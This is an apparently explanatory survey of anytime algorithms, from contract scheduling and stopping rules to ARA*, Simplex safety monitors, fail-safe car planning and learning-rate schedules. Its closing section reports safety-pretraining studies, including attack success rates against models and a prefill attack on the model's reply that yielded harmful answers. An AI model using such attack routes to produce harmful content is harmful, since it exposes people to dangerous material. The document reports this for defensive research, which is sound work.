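Information about the deadline helps more. Angelopoulos and Kamali scale a doubling schedule so that one contract finishes exactly at the predicted interruption. If the prediction is right, the longest completed contract is half the elapsed time, a ratio of 2, and if it is wrong, the ratio is still at most 4. But an interruption even slightly early leaves the long contract unfinished, and the ratio returns to about 4. They suggest leaving a margin. Finishing the contract 10% before the predicted time raises the ratio for a correct prediction to 2.22, but the schedule then tolerates an interruption up to 10% early.

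Often a designer knows only how likely different deadlines are. For this case, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) studies the ratio of the expected deadline to the expected length of the longest completed contract. For any known distribution, a schedule can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2 (about 2.77), or lower, while keeping the worst case at 4. For some distributions, no schedule with that worst case can get below 4 ln 2.

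### How researchers measured profiles

The factor of 4 holds without a performance profile, but dividing time between modules or deciding when to stop requires one, and researchers usually had to measure it.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, represent an algorithm's performance profile as a table with time divided into steps and quality into levels. Each entry gives the probability of having an answer of a certain quality after a certain time, based on statistics on the algorithm's performance. To measure a profile for the shortest-tour problem, a researcher can generate many sample maps, find the shortest tour of each, and run the anytime algorithm on all of them, recording at each step how the current tour compares with the shortest. A conditional profile needs these measurements for each level of input quality.

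Classical profiles were empirical too, and there was no proof that the next problem would follow the curve. They were useful because the class of problems was stable and someone could score the answers. For Boddy and Dean's courier robot, a profile from a thousand simulated cities would be a good guide to another such city, but not to one where half the points are blocked. The quality measure was also clear, since anyone can add up the length of a path.

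Even then, a system that can measure quality on sample problems may not be able to do so during a real run. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of two maps whose shortest tours have lengths 100 and 250. A tour of length 260 is nearly perfect on the second map and very poor on the first, so length alone is a bad predictor of how much the algorithm can still improve the tour. A system can sometimes use a proven bound on the error instead, as Horvitz did for probabilities. Otherwise it has to estimate the quality, and its decisions depend on the estimate's accuracy.

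Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, list further difficulties. Measuring a profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks of computing, and some problems are too hard to solve completely. Researchers have to measure the profile again after any change to the algorithm. They also have to choose the sample problems by guessing what the system will face later, and the average may describe any single run poorly.

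### Stopping when delay costs more than it gains

Sometimes there is no fixed deadline, but waiting still has a cost. The system then has to decide for itself when to stop. If *V*(*t*) is the expected value of the answer after time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long, the system should maximise *V*(*t*) − *C*(*t*). Another step of length Δ*t* is worthwhile if

*V*(*t* + Δ*t*) − *V*(*t*) > *C*(*t* + Δ*t*) − *C*(*t*).

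The system continues as long as the expected improvement is greater than the value lost to the extra delay. The interruptible classifier in the first section was right 50%, 75%, 88% and 94% of the time after one, two, three and four seconds. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each second of delay subtracts 0.10. The second and third seconds raise the answer's expected value by 0.25 and 0.13, so both are worthwhile. The fourth raises it by only 0.06, so the robot should stop after three.

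This rule considers only the next step. That is enough if the improvements keep shrinking and the harm from each further second of delay never decreases, because once one step isn't worth the delay, no later step will be. Zilberstein proved that under these conditions the rule is optimal for very small steps. Dean and Boddy's steepest-slope rule also depends on diminishing returns.

If the designer also knows in advance how the value of an answer will change with time, and the profile is fixed, the system can compute its stopping time before it starts. Zilberstein's examples of where this fails include intensive care, stock trading and highway driving, where events can suddenly make an answer more urgent. In these settings, the system has to keep checking the world as well as its own progress.

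The one-step rule may stop too early when returns do not diminish. According to Hansen and Zilberstein, this can happen with Horvitz's method for bounding probabilities, because the expected improvement may be flat in the near term and large a few steps later.

### Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programme

Hansen and Zilberstein wanted a rule that looks further ahead and uses what the system learns during the run. They replaced the ordinary profile with a dynamic performance profile, *P*(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*). This is the probability of having an answer of quality *q*′ after another Δ*t*, given that the current answer has quality *q*. If *U*(*q*, *t*) is the utility of acting at time *t* on an answer of quality *q*, the best achievable expected utility *V* satisfies

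*V*(*q*, *t*) = max { *U*(*q*, *t*), Σ *P*(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) }.

The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of running for one more step and then choosing optimally whether to stop. Dynamic programming works backwards from the algorithm's maximum running time, where the only choice is to stop. The system does this calculation before any run and stores the result as a table that lists "stop" or "continue" for each quality and time.

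In an example with made-up numbers, a route planner starts with a poor route and can run for at most two minutes. A poor route is worth 40, a fair one 45 and a good one 100, and each minute of delay subtracts 10 from that value. In one minute, a poor route has a 50% chance of becoming fair and otherwise stays poor. A fair route has an 80% chance of becoming good and otherwise stays fair.

1. After one minute with a fair route, stopping is worth 45 − 10 = 35. Another minute has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 45 − 20 = 69, so the planner should continue.
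2. After one minute with a poor route, stopping is worth 30 and another minute is worth 22.5, so it should stop.
3. At the start, stopping is worth 40. Running for a minute and then following the first two steps is worth 0.5 × 69 + 0.5 × 30 = 49.5, so it should run.

The one-step rule would never start the planner, because it compares 40 now with an expected 32.5 in a minute and does not count the chance of turning a fair route into a good one.

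So far the planner has checked the quality of its route for free. In practice a check may take time, especially if the system has to estimate the quality. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore added a price *C* for each check. The system now chooses how long to run next, and whether to check at the end of that time or stop without checking:

*V*(*q*, *t*) = max over Δ*t* of { Σ *P*(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) *U*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*), Σ *P*(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) − *C* }.

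In the example, running for two minutes without a check has an expected value of 45.75. Checking after the first minute raises this to 49.5, a gain of 3.75 before subtracting the overhead of the check. The planner should therefore check if the overhead is 2, but if it is 5, the planner should run for the full two minutes and use whatever route it has. Checking at every step and never checking are both special cases of this method, and the best plan is often somewhere in between.

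Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the resulting policy is optimal if future improvement depends only on the current quality (the Markov property). This condition fails if two runs with equally good answers have different prospects for improvement, for instance if one has not improved for a minute and the other has just improved. The proof also assumes that the probabilities and quality readings are correct. Because the policy maximises only average utility, the planner in the example still stops with a poor route half the time.

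### Predicting the profile or learning when to stop

Svegliato and colleagues predict answer quality during the run instead of measuring a profile beforehand. About every tenth of a second, their system records the quality of the current answer, fits a curve to all the qualities recorded so far in that run, and extends the curve to later times. It stops when no later point on the curve has a higher utility than the current answer, where utility rises with quality and falls with time. They also tested a version that checks only the next point.

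They compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods, which used profiles measured in advance. The test problems included shortest tours of 50 to 90 cities, with 50 maps of each size. The table shows the range of average utility lost across the five sizes:

| Stopping rule | Profile predicted during the run | Profile measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1.8% to 3.7% |
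| Considers only the next step | 14% to 37% | 34% to 57% |

Prediction during the run was better in both rows, but looking ahead made a much larger difference. The approach still needs a quality score during the run and a curve whose early part helps predict the rest. Svegliato and colleagues chose curve shapes that suit diminishing returns.

Motion planning often lacks such a curve. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) deals with anytime planners that look for a path around obstacles. Such a planner may improve a path slowly and then happen to find a completely different route, such as one that passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right. The quality then jumps in a way that is hard to predict from the earlier part of the curve. Because extrapolation is not feasible here, the method runs the planner on training problems, records the quality over time, and uses these records to build a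 decision model much like Hansen and Zilberstein's. It then computes the best stopping policy for that model.

The method works with any anytime motion planner without changes to the planner. But it again depends on training problems that resemble the later ones. A single run may also stop just before a much better path appears, because the policy can only use how often such sudden improvements happened in training.

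## Search with proven bounds and control with a safe fallback

Measured profiles describe how an algorithm usually performs. Some algorithms also provide a proof about the particular answer they have when time runs out. In search, the proof puts a limit on how much worse that answer can be than the best one. In control, it shows that a machine can stay safe, usually because a backup plan is ready if the computation fails.

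### A∗ with an inflated heuristic

A∗ (pronounced "A star") is a widely used algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path through a network, such as a road map. For each place *s* it has reached, it records *g*(*s*), the cost of the best path found so far from the start to *s*. It uses a heuristic *h*(*s*) to quickly estimate the remaining cost from *s* to the goal. Among the places waiting to be explored, A∗ repeatedly picks the one with the lowest *g* + *h* and updates the costs of its neighbours. It stops when the goal has the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, as with straight-line distance on a road map, the path A∗ finds has the lowest possible cost.

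To save time, a planner can multiply the heuristic by a factor ε greater than 1 and rank places by *g* + ε*h*. Places that seem close to the goal then move up the queue, so the search usually examines far fewer places. The path it finds may not be the shortest, but it is at most ε times as long as the shortest path.

The proof is short. Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest path. Until the search ends, at least one place *s* on that path is waiting with its correct cost *g*(*s*). The rest of the path costs *C* − *g*(*s*), and *h*(*s*) is no larger than that, so

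*g*(*s*) + ε*h*(*s*) ≤ *g*(*s*) + ε(*C* − *g*(*s*)) ≤ ε*C*.

The heuristic is zero at the goal, so the goal's total is the cost of the path found. The search accepts that path only when no waiting place has a lower total, so the path's cost is at most ε*C*. If the shortest route is 10 kilometres and ε is 2, the planner never returns a route longer than 20 kilometres.

A planner can turn this into an anytime algorithm by searching with a large ε, then a smaller one, and so on down to 1. Starting from scratch each time repeats a lot of work. *ARA∗* (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) introduced Anytime Repairing A∗, which reuses the earlier searches. When ε falls, many recorded costs are still correct. The algorithm only needs to revisit places whose cost has dropped since it last updated their neighbours, because the neighbours' costs may now be out of date.

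Within one search, ARA∗ examines each place at most once. If it later finds a cheaper way to a place it has already examined, it puts that place on a separate list for the next search. Likhachev and colleagues proved that each finished search still returns a path within a factor ε of the cheapest. On a small grid with obstacles, the two approaches examined these numbers of cells:

| ε | Separate A∗ searches | ARA∗ |
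|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Likhachev and colleagues also planned motions for a simulated robot arm with six joints, which has over 3 billion possible states. ARA∗ found a motion within a factor of 3 of the best in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the best motion ran out of memory. In a slightly simpler setting, ordinary A∗ found the best motion in 5.3 minutes. ARA∗ took 5.5 minutes, about 4% longer, to reach the same proven optimum through many small reductions in ε, and it provided usable motions along the way.

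The savings were larger when moving the joints near the base carried a larger penalty, which made the heuristic less informative. ARA∗ could guarantee a solution within a factor of 4.5 of optimal after 11.7 seconds, while separate A∗ searches needed 27.4 minutes.

A proven factor can be too loose to be very useful. For an arm with 20 joints, ARA∗ had a motion of cost 657 after 90 seconds, guaranteed to be at most 14.9 times the lowest possible cost. That lowest cost could be anywhere from about 44 to 657. ARA∗ also has no path to return until its first search finishes, although examining each place at most once limits how long that takes.

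### The gap between a solution and a lower bound

ARA∗ can often prove a better factor than ε by dividing the current path's cost by the lowest uninflated *g* + *h* among the places it may still need to examine. Unless the current path is already optimal, no path can cost less than this lowest *g* + *h*. If the current path costs 120 and the lowest *g* + *h* is 100, the path costs at most 1.2 times the minimum, even if ε is 2.

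Branch and bound uses the same comparison for many other problems, including finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. It divides the possible tours into groups, for example by whether they use a certain road. For each group it computes a lower bound, a length that no tour in the group can be shorter than. It often does this by dropping some of the rules and solving the easier problem that remains.

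Suppose the best tour so far is 120 kilometres long and the remaining groups of tours have lower bounds of 100, 112 and 125. The algorithm can discard the third group, since it can't contain a better tour. No tour is shorter than 100 kilometres, so the current tour is at most 20% longer than the shortest. This percentage is the optimality gap. If the algorithm now splits the first group into two with bounds of 108 and 116, the overall lower bound rises to 108 and the gap for the same tour falls to about 11%.

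The program in the first section could compare two tours but couldn't tell how far either was from the shortest. With a lower bound, it can calculate the most by which a tour could exceed the shortest. Both methods keep the best solution found and the highest lower bound proven, so the gap between the solution and the bound never grows.

Beam search, by contrast, keeps only a fixed number of partial solutions at each depth. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues note in *Triangle Search* (2023) that keeping more of them sometimes leads to a worse solution. Their algorithm gradually increases this number, but always keeps the best complete solution found so far and discards any partial solution that cannot lead to a better one.

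Triangle search did better than ARA∗ and another earlier anytime method in most of its published tests. ARA∗ did better on a puzzle about sorting a stack of 50 pancakes, where at least one version of ARA∗ solved every instance before triangle search solved any. Triangle search finds the best solution if it has enough time and memory, but as published, it reports its intermediate solutions without a bound. A user who stops it early may therefore have a better path than ARA∗ would give, but no proof of how good that path is.

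These proofs depend on correct costs and a heuristic that never overestimates. Suppose a route planner estimates travel times by assuming that no road allows more than 50 kilometres per hour, but one allows 80. Its estimates may be up to 1.6 times the true travel times. With ε = 2, the route could take up to 3.2 times as long as the fastest one, but the program would still report a bound of 2.

The map may also be wrong or change during the journey, and a bound computed on the old map may not hold on the new one. *Anytime Dynamic A∗* (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2005) extended the method to repair its path when new information about the network arrives. This restores the bound for the corrected map, but only after the vehicle detects the change.

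A path can meet a proven cost bound and still be unsafe. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun used ARA∗ on an outdoor rover, where it found a first plan in 0.56 seconds and needed 11.2 seconds to find the best one. To keep the rover away from obstacles, they assigned a high cost to the ground around them. But the first plan could cost up to 2.5 times as much as the best one, so it could have crossed more of this ground. If the rover must never enter an area, the planner has to enforce that as a separate constraint.

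### Imprecise computation

Computer scientists working on real-time systems developed imprecise computation to ensure that an acceptable result would always be ready by the deadline. It splits each job into a mandatory part that must finish and an optional part that the system may cut short.

Suppose a computer in a car runs two jobs every 100 milliseconds. Finding obstacles takes 70 milliseconds, of which the first 30 are mandatory. Reading road signs takes 60, of which the first 20 are mandatory. Running both in full would take 130 milliseconds, so one would be late. The mandatory parts take only 50, which leaves 50 for the 80 milliseconds of optional work. *Fast algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Shih, Liu and Chung, 1989) measures a job's error by its unfinished optional time. The total error here is 30 milliseconds, however the scheduler divides the spare time.

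Dean and Boddy's steepest-slope rule could give the road signs no time if obstacles were always worth more, whereas here the mandatory parts come first. Liu, Lin and Natarajan (1987) note in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results* that existing methods can check whether all the mandatory parts fit, because this is an ordinary scheduling problem with shorter jobs.

The prototype system Concord runs a supervisor alongside each computation. The supervisor records intermediate results with measures of their error, and passes on the latest recorded result if the computation runs out of time or crashes. Programmers can tell it to record a new result only if the error measures have improved. The recorded result then never gets worse by those measures, even if the computation later produces worse results.

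The designer has to know the longest time each mandatory part can take. If a part takes longer than the designer assumed, it may miss its deadline or make another job miss one. The designer also has to decide what counts as an acceptable result. A blurred video frame may be fine for a viewer, but a rough list of obstacles may leave out a pedestrian even if it is ready on time.

*Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2020) applies the same split between mandatory and optional parts to neural networks. Its scheduler drops the optional parts that matter least for the current inputs. In tests with an image-recognition network, it raised overall accuracy by 10% to 20% while missing almost no deadlines. The mandatory part ensures that the network returns a label, but the label may be wrong.

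### Predictive control that keeps its last plan

Model predictive control is a way to steer a system such as a chemical reactor or a vehicle. At each step, the controller measures the system's state, uses a model to plan several moves ahead, and carries out only the first move. Early proofs that this keeps a system stable usually assumed that the controller finds the best plan every time. For nonlinear systems, it often can't do so before the next move is due.

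Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that under mild conditions the controller doesn't need the best plan. It needs a feasible one to start with, meaning a plan that satisfies the constraints. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, describe a version that works like this:

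1. Carry out the first move of the current plan and remove it from the plan.
2. Add one move at the end, using a simple control rule that the designer has already proved to work near the target.
3. Give this shifted plan to the optimiser as a starting point, known as a warm start.
4. Use the optimiser's plan if it is feasible and costs no more than the warm start. Otherwise use the warm start.

For example, suppose a cart is 3 metres from its target, can move up to 1 metre per step, and plans three moves at a time. Each step costs the square of the distance plus the square of the move. Every plan must end within 1 metre of the target, where the simple rule is to move straight there. If a plan ends a distance *d* from the target, its cost includes 2*d*² for that final move. The table shows what happens if the optimiser fails at every step and the cart always uses the warm start:

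| Step | Distance | Planned moves | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 m | 1, 1, 0.5 | 16.75 |
| 1 | 2 m | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 1 m | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 m | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first plan costs more than the best possible plan, which would cost 16.67, but the cart still reaches its target. At each step, the remaining cost falls by the cost of the move just made. The move added at the end doesn't cancel this reduction, because the designer chose the final cost to cover it. The remaining cost therefore keeps falling until the cart reaches the target, and any improvements the optimiser finds lower it further.

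This is an anytime algorithm with a useful answer ready before it starts. The designer has to provide the first feasible plan, an accurate model, and a control rule that works near the target. In real systems, a disturbance can also make the warm start infeasible. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the target after its first move, and something pushes it to 3.2 metres away. The warm start would now leave it 1.2 metres from the target, outside the 1 metre limit, but the controller can still find another feasible plan. If the push leaves the cart 4.5 metres away, no three-move plan can meet the limit.

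Allan and colleagues proved that the system stays close to its target if disturbances and measurement errors are small enough, but their theorem doesn't specify how small they must be for a particular machine. They also replaced hard limits on the system's state with penalties, because a disturbance can make a hard limit impossible to satisfy. In *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011) argue that even a controller designed for a given range of disturbances needs a way to respond when no feasible plan exists, because real disturbances may fall outside that range.

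For linear systems, *Input-to-state stabilization of feasible model predictive controllers for linear systems* describes a way to blend the shifted previous plan with the output of any other controller, even one that would be unstable by itself, while keeping the system stable. A learned model could therefore propose the moves without a proof that the model itself is stable.

### The Simplex architecture

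A Simplex architecture lets a designer use an unverified controller, as long as a verified one can take over in time. It has a high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sha in 2001.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can still bring the system back to safety. In the narrow street from the first section, the safe controller could brake, and the car would need 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 27 metres from the wall, or earlier if the other controller might accelerate between checks.

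If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road may start braking 25 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 44 kilometres per hour. The car crashes even though the monitor and the brakes work as designed, because the recoverable region is wrong for a wet road.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used the approach with a neural network that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, their monitor combines the angles and speeds into a single index. When the index reaches 1, the edge of the estimated recoverable region, the safe controller takes over. The network regains control only when the index is below 0.1, which prevents repeated switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the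 network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller brought it back.

The monitor also checks whether the network's output has arrived on time. If it is late, the safe controller can act instead. The software and chips that run neural networks are built for average speed, and their delays vary a lot. In 10,000 measurements, the full round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period.

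Nesti and colleagues could not compute the recoverable region exactly, so they used an approximation designed to fit inside it. They tested the edge of this approximation in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the safe controller handled every state they tested. They note that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee. A full guarantee would also require the monitor to predict the next state before allowing each move, because one bad move could take the pendulum out of the recoverable region. They left out this prediction because computing time was tight and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

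Simplex has several alternatives. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), filters that correct each unsafe action can make a system switch rapidly back and forth, and methods that blend two controllers are hard to certify. A third approach, computing every state the system might reach, takes a lot of processing. Simplex avoids much of this computation during operation, but if its estimate of the recoverable region is cautious, the monitor interrupts the better controller more often than necessary.

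Researchers now propose Simplex for many kinds of learned systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines it with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. GURU applies it to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations, with validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms as the verified components and a rules engine to choose between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to be as capable as the learned one. A controller that can only stop a vehicle is enough if stopping is safe and the monitor switches to it early enough.

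### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

In traffic, the recoverable region keeps changing as other road users move. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore compute a new fallback while the car is driving. Each planning cycle works as follows:

1. Any motion planner proposes an intended motion.
2. The verifier computes all the places that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
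3. It finds the last point on the intended motion from which the car can still avoid all of these places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended motion up to that point. If not, the car continues with its previous verified plan, including the fail-safe ending.

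The safety proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is assumed to be safe. In each later cycle, it either has a new verified plan or keeps the old one, which already accounts for everything other road users may legally do. If the computation fails, the car may brake unnecessarily, but it still has a safe plan. The car may start a partial motion only if a safe ending is ready, which also addresses Petti and Fraichard's concern about such motions.

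Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they deliberately used a bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail.

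Pek and Althoff also tested how often the method would intervene in real traffic, using recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, the method could not verify 101 of 6,157 motions, or 1.64%. They examined each case and found that about half of the interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The rest were false alarms, most of them because the method didn't yet include right-of-way rules, and about a quarter because the optimiser failed to find a fail-safe trajectory. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%.

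A learned model can supply the intended motion, because the proof doesn't depend on how the planner chose it. But Pek and Althoff don't use machine learning for the fail-safe trajectories, because they want that part to meet strict time limits and be open to inspection.

The method assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that the models of the car and its brakes are accurate enough. Designers can allow for some error by treating obstacles as larger than they are, but this doesn't help with an obstacle the sensors miss. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call their guarantee "legal safety" because it covers everything other road users may do within the traffic rules. If another driver breaks those rules, the car could still be in a collision while following a verified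 plan.

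## Training that can be stopped and the model used

The search and control methods above produce one path or plan when interrupted. Training can also be interrupted, and the partial answer is then a strategy or model used to make many decisions.

### A robot that acts while it learns

Grefenstette and Ramsey (1992), in *An Approach to Anytime Learning*, took the term "anytime" from Dean and Boddy's work. Their robot runs an execution module and a learning module at the same time. The execution module controls the robot with the best strategy found so far. The learning module tests new strategies in a simulation and passes on better ones as it finds them, so the robot never has to wait for the learning to finish.

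In *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models*, Grefenstette and Ramsey describe how the system copes with a changing world. Each strategy is a set of if-then rules, and a genetic algorithm produces new strategies by combining and altering good ones. A monitor compares what the robot observes, such as the speed of another robot, with the simulation's settings. If they differ, the monitor corrects the settings and restarts learning from strategies that worked before in similar conditions.

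They tested the system on a game of cat and mouse, where one robot follows another and tries to stay unnoticed. After each change in the other robot's behaviour, the system improved much faster than a version with the monitor turned off. All these tests were also simulations.

The robot always has a strategy, and the learner can rank strategies by their simulated scores. But those scores are only as accurate as the simulation, and until the monitor detects a change, the robot may be using a strategy suited to earlier conditions. The problem is harder in *Punctuated Anytime Learning*, which adapts the idea to simple robots. Its learner runs on a separate computer with no direct link to the robot's sensors, and the robot downloads the best strategy only periodically.

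### The fixed end of a cosine schedule

Developers usually train a language model in one long run and periodically save copies of its weights, called checkpoints. Training changes the weights slightly after each batch of text, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. A high rate makes progress faster, but because each batch is a noisy sample, it also keeps the weights fluctuating around good values. They settle only when the rate falls.

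The standard way to lower the rate is cosine decay. After a short warm-up, the rate at token *t* of a run planned for *T* tokens is

*η*(*t*) = ½ *η*ₘₐₓ (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)).

The planned length *T* affects every step, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. After 50 billion tokens, three runs with different plans have very different rates:

| Planned length | Learning rate after 50 billion tokens |
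|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 0 |
| 100 billion tokens | 50% of the peak |
| 200 billion tokens | 85% of the peak |

All three were trained on the same amount of text, but only the first has settled. Cosine decay therefore behaves much like a contract algorithm. A run stopped halfway still leaves a working model, but it is worse than one whose decay was planned for that length from the start.

Training past the planned end doesn't work well either. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), resuming after the cosine schedule ends gives a worse model than a single schedule of the full length. A developer could apply the doubling construction and train for 1, 2, 4 and more units of text, but each run would start from scratch.

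### A constant rate and a short decay

A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) compared it with cosine decay in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. When the final decay took 20% of the steps, the best runs under each schedule matched almost perfectly at several training lengths. On a run of 20 billion tokens, a decay over only 5% of the steps nearly matched cosine.

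*Survey of Optimizers* relays one explanation that compares training to moving along a river valley with steep sides. At a constant high learning rate, the model makes progress down the valley while bouncing between its walls. Lowering the rate at the end stops the bouncing, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, drops sharply.

A developer can save a checkpoint before the decay, run the decay to finish one copy of the model, and later continue training from the checkpoint. Suppose the developer wants finished models after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units of text. Separate cosine runs would use 63 units in total. One long run with a 10% decay for each model would use 35.1 units, because the five earlier decays add 3.1 units to the 32 needed for the largest model.

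Training this way is still not fully interruptible, because the developer needs time to run the decay. If someone asks for the model after 60 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, a decay that makes up 10% of the whole run takes another 6.7 billion tokens. If there isn't time for that, the developer has to use the weights from before the decay or an older finished model.

Researchers have not settled how long before the end of training the learning rate should start to decay. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations based on optimisation theory that decay should last for the whole run if the peak rate is fully tuned, but that a shorter decay could be best if the peak rate is fixed. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a different theoretical model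 and finds that, in one regime, the best share of the run to spend on decay shrinks as the run gets longer.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging checkpoints can remove the noise without lowering the learning rate. Suppose the best value of a weight is 1.0 and training keeps moving it between 0.9 and 1.1. Averaging the weight over many checkpoints gives a value close to 1.0, even if no single checkpoint has it. The average is kept as a separate copy, so the main run can continue at a high learning rate.

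Hägele and colleagues found that averaging weights over a fixed window improved models throughout training but didn't fully close the gap to a final decay. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, instead let the window grow with the run. At 50 billion tokens, for example, the weights from 2 billion tokens earlier count half as much as the latest ones. They require that an anytime schedule not depend on the run's final length and that it compete, at any point, with a cosine run tuned for exactly that length.

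They trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters on up to about 106 billion tokens. For comparison, they tuned a separate cosine run for each doubling of the training length. They tested averaging with a constant rate and with a rate that eventually falls as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. To imitate real use, they chose the settings at an early checkpoint, at four times the shortest length, and kept them from then on:

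- For the smaller model, the loss stayed within 0.0051 of the tuned cosine runs with the constant rate, and within 0.0041 with the falling rate, up to 32 times the shortest length. A difference of 0.005 means that the model gives the correct next token about 0.5% less probability on average.
- For the larger model, both schedules beat cosine at every length tested from that checkpoint onwards.

The same settings did worse than cosine at the shortest length, so the result does not cover the earliest checkpoints. Meterez and colleagues also proved that in linear regression, a simplified problem, averaging with a suitable falling learning rate improves the model at nearly the best possible rate. The evidence for language models is experimental, and much larger models may behave differently.

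Another experiment supports the explanation about noise. With very large batches, which are less noisy, a constant learning rate with averaging generally beat a cosine schedule at every training length except the shortest. Schedule-free optimisers, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, build averaging into the training method, so developers need no schedule.

### Capable before it is trained to behave

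A low loss means that a model predicts text well, including harmful text. During post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers usually teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A pretraining checkpoint can therefore be capable before anyone has trained it to do either.

A model whose training is stopped early may already recognise harmful content. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) tested a detector that reads the internal activity of OLMo2-7B, an open language model, at different points in its training. The detector's F1 score, which is 100 for perfect detection, was 50 after 1 billion tokens, 72 after 42 billion, 80 at the end of pretraining and 90 after instruction tuning. About three-quarters of the improvement during pretraining came in the first 1% of the tokens. But a model can represent a request as harmful and still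 comply with it.

Several groups have moved training for good conduct into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text that included rewritten versions of harmful web pages, refusals and moral lessons. Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the model trained on this text completed 11%.

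After ordinary safety training, both kinds of model complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference returned when the researchers trained them further on harmless maths problems. The table shows how often attacks then succeeded as they added each kind of data:

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
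| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus warning tags, with a search that avoids text likely to trigger them | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe here, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to such text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found another weakness of filtering. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and removed every text that explained how to cause a harmful effect. The model could still work out how to cause one from texts about side effects. Attackers obtained harmful answers 31% of the time by writing the start of the model's reply, and 43% of the time after harmless further training.

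Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated both problems, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Li and colleagues had more success keeping the side-effect texts and inserting a short safety verdict after each passage. The two attack rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

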